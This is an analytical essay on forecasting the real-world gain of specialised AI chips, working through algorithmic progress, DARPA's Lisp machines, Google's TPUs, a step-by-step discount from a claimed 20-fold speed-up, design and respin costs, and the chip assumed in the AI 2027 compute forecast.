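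Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that saves a factor of 2 in a run of 10^15 operations and a factor of 1,000 in a run of 10^25. If the saving grows smoothly in between, five times as much computation makes the saving about 1.5 times larger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training computation for leading language models at 5 times a year. In this example, measured algorithmic progress would therefore be about 1.5 times a year even if nobody invented a new algorithm.

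Algorithmic progress is hard to forecast on its own, because part of the apparent progress would stop if AI companies stopped enlarging their training runs. Better hardware may also speed up the search for algorithms by letting researchers try more ideas, as *Why does hardware grow like algorithms?* conjectures.

It is sometimes unclear whether a gain came from hardware or algorithmic progress. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. GPUs already existed in 2012, but someone had to write software that used them well.

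### A new algorithm and an old circuit

The owner of a programmable machine can use a new algorithm as soon as someone has written the program, while a fixed circuit keeps the algorithm it had when its designers finished it. A new algorithm can therefore help a special-purpose chip, make it outdated or justify building a new one.

Owners of AI chips benefit from better training data by loading new weights, which nearly every AI chip except HC1 can do. If Epoch AI is right about the importance of data, owners of transformer chips may miss much less of the progress in AI than the chips' narrow design suggests, while owners of HC1 miss nearly all of it.

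A new algorithm is more likely to help only the programmable computers that specialised hardware competes with. For example, the number field sieve on ordinary PCs removed much of TWINKLE's projected gain. Even GPUs can be too specialised for a new algorithm. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs, whose circuits favour matrix multiplication.

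Other discoveries make new hardware more attractive. Researchers found that they could remove many of a network's weights with little harm, but in 2020 most chips couldn't take advantage of the irregular gaps this left. The first chips with some support for such gaps were already on sale, and Hooker expected later ones to support them better. A designer who starts after a discovery like this can build it into the circuit. Better algorithms can also reduce the size of the machine a task needs before anyone builds it, which explains much of the fall in estimates for quantum factoring.

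Algorithmic progress can greatly shorten a fixed chip's useful life. Suppose the chip starts with ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. If GPUs improve by 49% a year and algorithms don't change, the lead lasts nearly six years. If algorithms also improve threefold each year and only the GPU can use the improvements, it lasts about 18 months. Most cases will fall between the two. Most published rates of algorithmic progress are for training, so they can't be used directly in this calculation for a chip that runs finished models.

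Popular hardware has a further advantage because researchers tend to pursue ideas that run well on the machines they have. Hooker argues that this tendency held back neural networks for decades, when ordinary processors suited other approaches to AI. The tendency now favours methods that suit GPUs, and a rare chip benefits from that research only if its circuits suit the same methods.

### DARPA's Lisp machines

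In the early 1980s most AI researchers wrote programs that followed explicit logical rules, and many used the programming language Lisp. Several companies sold Lisp machines, computers designed to run it. In 1983 DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme to buy computers for the AI researchers it funded. According to Good Science Project, the researchers were confident that they would need Lisp machines in the coming years.

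The programme bought its first 30 machines in March 1984 for $2.8 million, or about $93,000 each. By the end of 1985 it had spent over $8 million. Lisp machines normally sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and the programme's buyers negotiated discounts of about 35% to 45%.

As early as 1986, nearly all the researchers wanted general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun instead of Lisp machines. The workstations sold for a third or a quarter of the price, ran Lisp well enough and could do many other things. Even at a discount of 35% to 45%, a Lisp machine cost 1.7 to 2.6 times as much as a workstation at full price.

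A simple trend forecast would have predicted a gap of about this size. If the two kinds of computer had been equally good value in 1983, and the price of ordinary computing had then halved every 18 months while Lisp machines did not improve, workstations would have become three to four times cheaper in 2.4 to 3 years. DARPA had reason to expect something similar, because some of its other projects relied on computers becoming 10 to 100 times better by the end of the decade.

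The researchers were right about Lisp as a language, which Hooker notes remained one of the two favourites in AI until the mid-1990s. Demand for Lisp software therefore outlasted demand for Lisp machines by about ten years, and no new algorithm was needed to displace the machines. If researchers had also switched to neural networks in the 1980s, the machines would have been an even worse purchase, because neural networks were awkward to write in Lisp.

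DARPA's spending may still have been reasonable. The programme cost a little over $15 million between 1984 and 1992, and researchers could start work at once instead of waiting for better workstations. But the people choosing the computers weren't paying for them, so they had little reason to worry about how soon they would want to replace the machines.

### The case for specialising now

Lisp machines competed with general-purpose processors that were improving quickly. For decades, makers could fit more transistors on a chip, and each smaller transistor used less power, so new chips ran faster without overheating. Those power savings have largely ended, and the shrinking has slowed. Hooker argues that this has changed the economics of chip design. Previously, a specialised chip might lose its lead to the next generation of general-purpose processors before it had paid for itself. Designers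 now have to look for other ways to improve performance, and specialisation is an obvious one to try first.

Google's experience is good evidence for this view. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that the performance of a complete system grew 3,600-fold over five generations while the basic design stayed the same. The largest systems had 36 times as many processors, so each processor became about 100 times faster. The paper presents this as an answer to the "Accelerator Wall", the claim that after a couple of generations most of a specialised chip's improvement comes from better manufacturing. It is a partial answer at best, because the 100-fold gain includes better manufacturing and Google is describing its own product.

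The TPU also lasted because its designers specialised it for matrix multiplication, which stayed useful as the kinds of network changed. Hooker called matrix multiplication a safe target because it was here to stay, and reported that a chip is worth making only if demand for its task will last more than three years.

The slowdown in ordinary processors is only limited help to a new AI chip, because its main rivals are GPUs, which have also become specialised. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes specialisation as a way to keep performance rising, "at least temporarily". The rule of thumb for the years of the DES machines was that computing got twice as cheap every 18 months, which means performance per dollar improved by 59% a year. For AI chips, it still improves by about 49% a year. Hooker puts the time to develop a chip at two to three years, and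 at that rate its rivals become 2.2 to 3.3 times better value before it goes on sale.

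## Working out a discount for an AI chip that does not yet exist

Rivals' progress during development is one of several reasons to discount a projected speed-up. The company may also have picked a weak baseline, and the chip may speed up only part of the work, run below its claimed utilisation, or never ship. Each correction is simple to calculate, but some of the inputs are little better than guesses.

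### From 20 times to 3.5

Take a hypothetical company that is planning a chip with 20 times the performance per dollar of today's GPUs on 90% of a customer's work. A forecaster can correct the claim in five steps:

1. Check the baseline. The comparison should use the best GPU on sale, running good software, at the price this customer would pay. Suppose it does, so the 20 stands.
2. Account for the rest of the work. The other 10% runs at its old speed, so by Amdahl's law the whole job gains 1/(0.1 + 0.9/20), or 6.9 times.
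3. Check the utilisation. If the chip will keep fewer of its circuits busy than the company assumes, reduce the 20 and repeat step 2. Suppose the assumption is right, so the 6.9 stands.
4. Allow for delay, counting from the date of the baseline to the day the customer can use the chip. If that takes two years and rivals improve 1.4 times a year, they will be 1.96 times better by then, which leaves a gain of 3.5.
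5. Allow for failure. If the chip never ships, the customer buys GPUs instead, for a gain of 1 (not 0). With a 70% chance of shipping, the expected gain is 0.7 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 1, or about 2.8.

The 2.8 applies to a customer with a fixed budget, because it is the average amount of work the money will buy. A customer with a fixed amount of work should average the bills instead. The expected bill is 0.7/3.5 + 0.3 = 0.5 times the GPU bill, so the gain is only 2.0.

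Step 4 also assumes that the hardware for the other 10% of the work is two years old when the chip arrives. That is right if the new chip does this work itself. If ordinary computers do it, the customer can buy the latest ones, and the gain after two years is 5.3 instead of 3.5.

### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI measured AI chips improving by a factor of 1.49 a year. Using that rate instead of 1.4 lowers the gain before allowing for failure from 3.5 to 3.1. The table starts from 3.1 and changes one input at a time.

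| Input | Starting value | Less favourable | Gain | More favourable | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best GPU at the accelerated work | Same as baseline | Twice as good | 1.7 | – | – |
| Share of work accelerated | 90% | 80% | 1.9 | 95% | 4.6 |
| Time until the chip is in use | 2 years | 3 years | 2.1 | 1 year | 4.6 |
| Speed-up on the accelerated work | 20 | 10 | 2.4 | 40 | 3.7 |
| Rivals' yearly improvement | 49% | 66% | 2.5 | 36% | 3.7 |
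| Chance of shipping | 100% | 70% | 2.5 | – | – |

The 36% and 66% are the ends of Epoch AI's 90% range.

The advertised speed-up has little effect on the gain. Halving it reduces the gain by less than a quarter. Even an infinitely fast chip would give a gain of 4.5, slightly less than the original chip would give if it arrived a year sooner.

A weak GPU baseline distorts the projected speedup much more than an overestimate of the new chip's speed does. The accelerated work takes 90% of the job's time on GPUs, so doing it twice as fast there would nearly halve the total time. The same work takes only 31% of the shorter job on the new chip, so doing it at half the projected speed would lengthen that job by less than a third.

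Errors also combine. If the chip makes 80% of the work 10 times faster and takes three years to arrive, the gain is 1.1 times, before allowing for failure.

These figures assume the customer keeps using the same AI model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen 5 to 10 times a year, through competition, better hardware and better algorithms. A chip that benefited from none of this would lose a 6.9-fold lead in 10 to 14 months. This is close to a worst case, but it is a real risk for a chip like HC1, which can't load newer models.

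### What the design costs

A buyer also has to recover the one-time cost of designing the chip. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates this at $725 million for a fairly large chip on a 2-nanometre process, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (checking the design before manufacture). Shilov, in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, notes that the estimate assumes a company with no earlier designs to reuse. Start-ups license whatever they can, and large companies already have working designs and software.

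Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* compares IBS's 2014 and 2018 estimates of the cost of designing a chip. The estimate for 16 or 14 nanometres fell from about $310 million to $106 million, and the estimate for 28 nanometres fell from about $85 million to $51 million. Either IBS had overestimated or design became cheaper as engineers learned each process. Similar reductions would lower the 2-nanometre estimate to between $250 million and $435 million. Innovium, a start-up, built its first chip with $150 million of funding.

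Manufacturing has become more expensive too. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, a set of masks costs over $1 million at 28 nanometres, over $10 million at 7 and around $40 million at 3. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) projects a cost of up to $45,000 per wafer for the process after 2 nanometres, compared with the $5,000 Shamir and Tromer assumed for TWIRL.

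For the biggest AI companies, though, the design cost is a small obstacle. A 3.1-fold gain saves 68% of the GPU bill, so a $500 million design pays for itself once the chips replace about $740 million of GPUs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Saving 10% on a tenth of that spending would cover the design. The one-time cost explains much of why nobody publicly built TWIRL, but it is a weak reason to expect OpenAI to give up on a chip.

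### First chips rarely work as they should

First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough for production. Otherwise, engineers fix the design and pay for another version, called a respin. Flaherty, in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, reports survey success rates of 32% for 2020, 24% for 2022 and 14% for 2024.

The next survey, Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on ASICs and similar chips. Many were designing AI accelerators. Only 5% of the ASIC group reported first-silicon success, which would be 16 people if all 320 answered. Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits from alarming results. It also changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the fall from 2022 is less certain than the fall from 2024 to 2026.

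Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* describes the decline as especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the big cloud companies. AI companies designing their first chip are in much the same position.

Most projects also run late. Siemens' *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* found 66% of ASIC projects behind schedule, and Flaherty's article puts the figure for chip projects two years later at 75%.

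Chips with bugs can still be usable, so none of this means that 95% of chips fail. Anton's first chips had six logic bugs, and the team worked around all of them in software. A respin mainly causes delay. According to Reuters, a tape-out takes about six months and costs tens of millions of dollars. In the example, one extra six-month round lowers the gain from 3.1 to 2.5, and two rounds lower it to 2.1. A forecaster should therefore add at least one respin to the schedule, unless the company has already done so.

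The chance that a chip ships is harder to estimate, because respins and delays don't show how often projects are cancelled. The 70% in the example is a guess. The best guide is probably how far the project has got. A company waiting for chips from the factory should get a much higher figure than a university team with a simulation, as in Chiplet Cloud.

### Utilisation on both sides

Most chips fall well short of their peak arithmetic rate, but the projection needs correcting for this only if the new chip falls further short than its rival. Suppose the company compared peak rates, and its chip reaches the 40% of peak that Peng and colleagues reported for TPUs while GPUs reach 50%. The speed-up on the accelerated work then falls from 20 to 16, but the final gain falls only from 3.1 to 2.9.

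The correction is larger if the company assumes unusually high utilisation for its own chip, as Etched did with 90%. At 50%, the 20 would fall to 11 and the final gain to 2.5.

### The chip in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimates how much computing power the companies in the scenario would have. He measures it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 GPU.

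Dean assumes that by 2027 the leading AI company will have its own chip for running models. The unit he describes has as much silicon as 60 H100s and costs $600,000. It has the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 200. Compared with an H100 at $40,000, it provides 6.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar and 13 times as much bandwidth. But the H100 dates from 2022, and Dean expects Nvidia to offer a $100,000 GPU by 2027 with the bandwidth of 5.3 H100s. Against that GPU, the in-house chip has about 6 times as much bandwidth per dollar.

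As early signs of such a chip, Dean mentions that OpenAI had hired prolific TPU designers from Google and planned to design its first chip in 2025. He also assumes that AI companies will automate chip design in 2027. These are reasons to expect a chip, but they don't show why its advantage should be sixfold rather than, say, twofold.

Dean's speed estimate leaves out one of the usual discounts because it assumes the memory always runs at its full rated speed. In one example, each chip reads 16 terabytes from memory to write one token for every user in a batch. Dean divides the chip's bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second by 16 and gets 45 tokens per second for each user. He is much more cautious about arithmetic, assuming 40% utilisation in training and 10% when OpenAI serves its customers.

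The specialised chip hardly affects Dean's forecast of the world's total computing power. He expects the average AI chip made in 2027 to be 2.4 times as efficient as an H100 for its size, or 2.2 times if the specialised chips are left out. The difference accounts for about 5 million of the 60 million H100-equivalents he projects for that year.

It matters far more to Dean's estimate of how many AI researchers the company could run. For late 2027, he allocates 1 million H100-equivalents of arithmetic to running them, and special chips with that much arithmetic would have the bandwidth of 2 million H100s. Nvidia's B200 has 2.5 times the arithmetic of an H100 but only 2.2 times the bandwidth, so B200s with the same total arithmetic would have the bandwidth of about 880,000 H100s. If bandwidth is the limiting factor, the company could run about 260,000 AI researchers at the same speed, instead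 of the 600,000 in the forecast.

Supply could limit the numbers further. AI chips usually need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, and advanced packaging to connect it to the processor. Dean lowers his estimate of annual capacity growth for each from 2 times to 1.65 times because both are becoming harder to make. Their manufacturers were planning on about 1.6 times. The maker of a new chip that uses both has to compete with Nvidia for them, so even a good design may reach few customers.

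### What has happened since 2025

Dean's totals have held up well so far. He projected that yearly production of AI computing power would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 each year between 2024 and 2027. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in sales since 2024 at a factor of about 2.5 a year. He expected the leading company to spend $40 billion on compute in 2026, and OpenAI's figure is $50 billion.

Specialised chips have also become a large part of the market. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is about a third of what Dean projected for all AI chips in an average quarter that year.

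His sixfold advantage is still untested. OpenAI's account of its Jalapeño chip gives no performance per dollar. The closest comparison is Google's TPU v6e, which had 6.3 times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100 in Epoch AI's data for the third quarter of 2024. That figure uses what Google pays for the chip, which is roughly the right price for Google to use when choosing between its own chips and Nvidia's, though it leaves out the design cost. But Nvidia's GB200 was on sale by the next quarter and cut the lead to 3.3 times.

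Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* instead extends existing trends in computing power, investment and hardware to 2030. It lists chip shortages and the automation of research among what could break those trends. A trend forecast like this already includes some specialised chips, since Epoch AI's data on performance per dollar cover TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Adding a separate jump for specialised chips therefore risks counting part of the gain twice.

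### Discounting too much

A forecaster who read about TWINKLE and assumed that every projection is wildly optimistic would have badly underestimated Anton, which reached 16,400 nanoseconds of simulation per day. Dividing Anton's projected speed by 39, the factor by which Wiener's 1997 estimate for DES was wrong, would have given 372, less than the 471 that ordinary computers reached by 2009.

Small amounts of caution also compound. If a forecaster makes five corrections and sets each one 20% too low, the final figure will be about a third of what it should be. Some corrections also overlap. A company may already have allowed for a respin in its schedule, and a speed measured on real work already includes poor utilisation. Once independent tests have confirmed the 20-fold claim in the example, the forecaster only needs to correct for the rest of the work and the delay.

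Forecasters can also miss a jump by measuring the wrong quantity. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. The first measure includes memory and the connections between chips, which are often the bottleneck for agents. A forecaster who counted only arithmetic would have missed more than half of the growth. Specialised chips may not have caused this gain, but a chip designed for fast memory access could surprise forecasters in the same way.

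Such a chip could also avoid the limit on the supply of high-bandwidth memory. A commenter on *The case for fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* asked whether chips without this memory would leave packaging as the main constraint in the *AI 2027* forecast. If so, even a chip that was no cheaper to run than a GPU could add to the world's supply of computing power, because it wouldn't use up the memory that GPUs need.

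A single expected gain can hide a small chance of a very large one. Suppose a chip has a 30% chance of never shipping, a 60% chance of a twofold gain and a 10% chance of a tenfold gain. If never shipping counts as a gain of 1, the expected gain is 2.5. That figure may be enough for a customer choosing between suppliers, but someone planning for how many AI agents a rival could soon be running also needs to know about the 10% chance of ten times as many for the same money.
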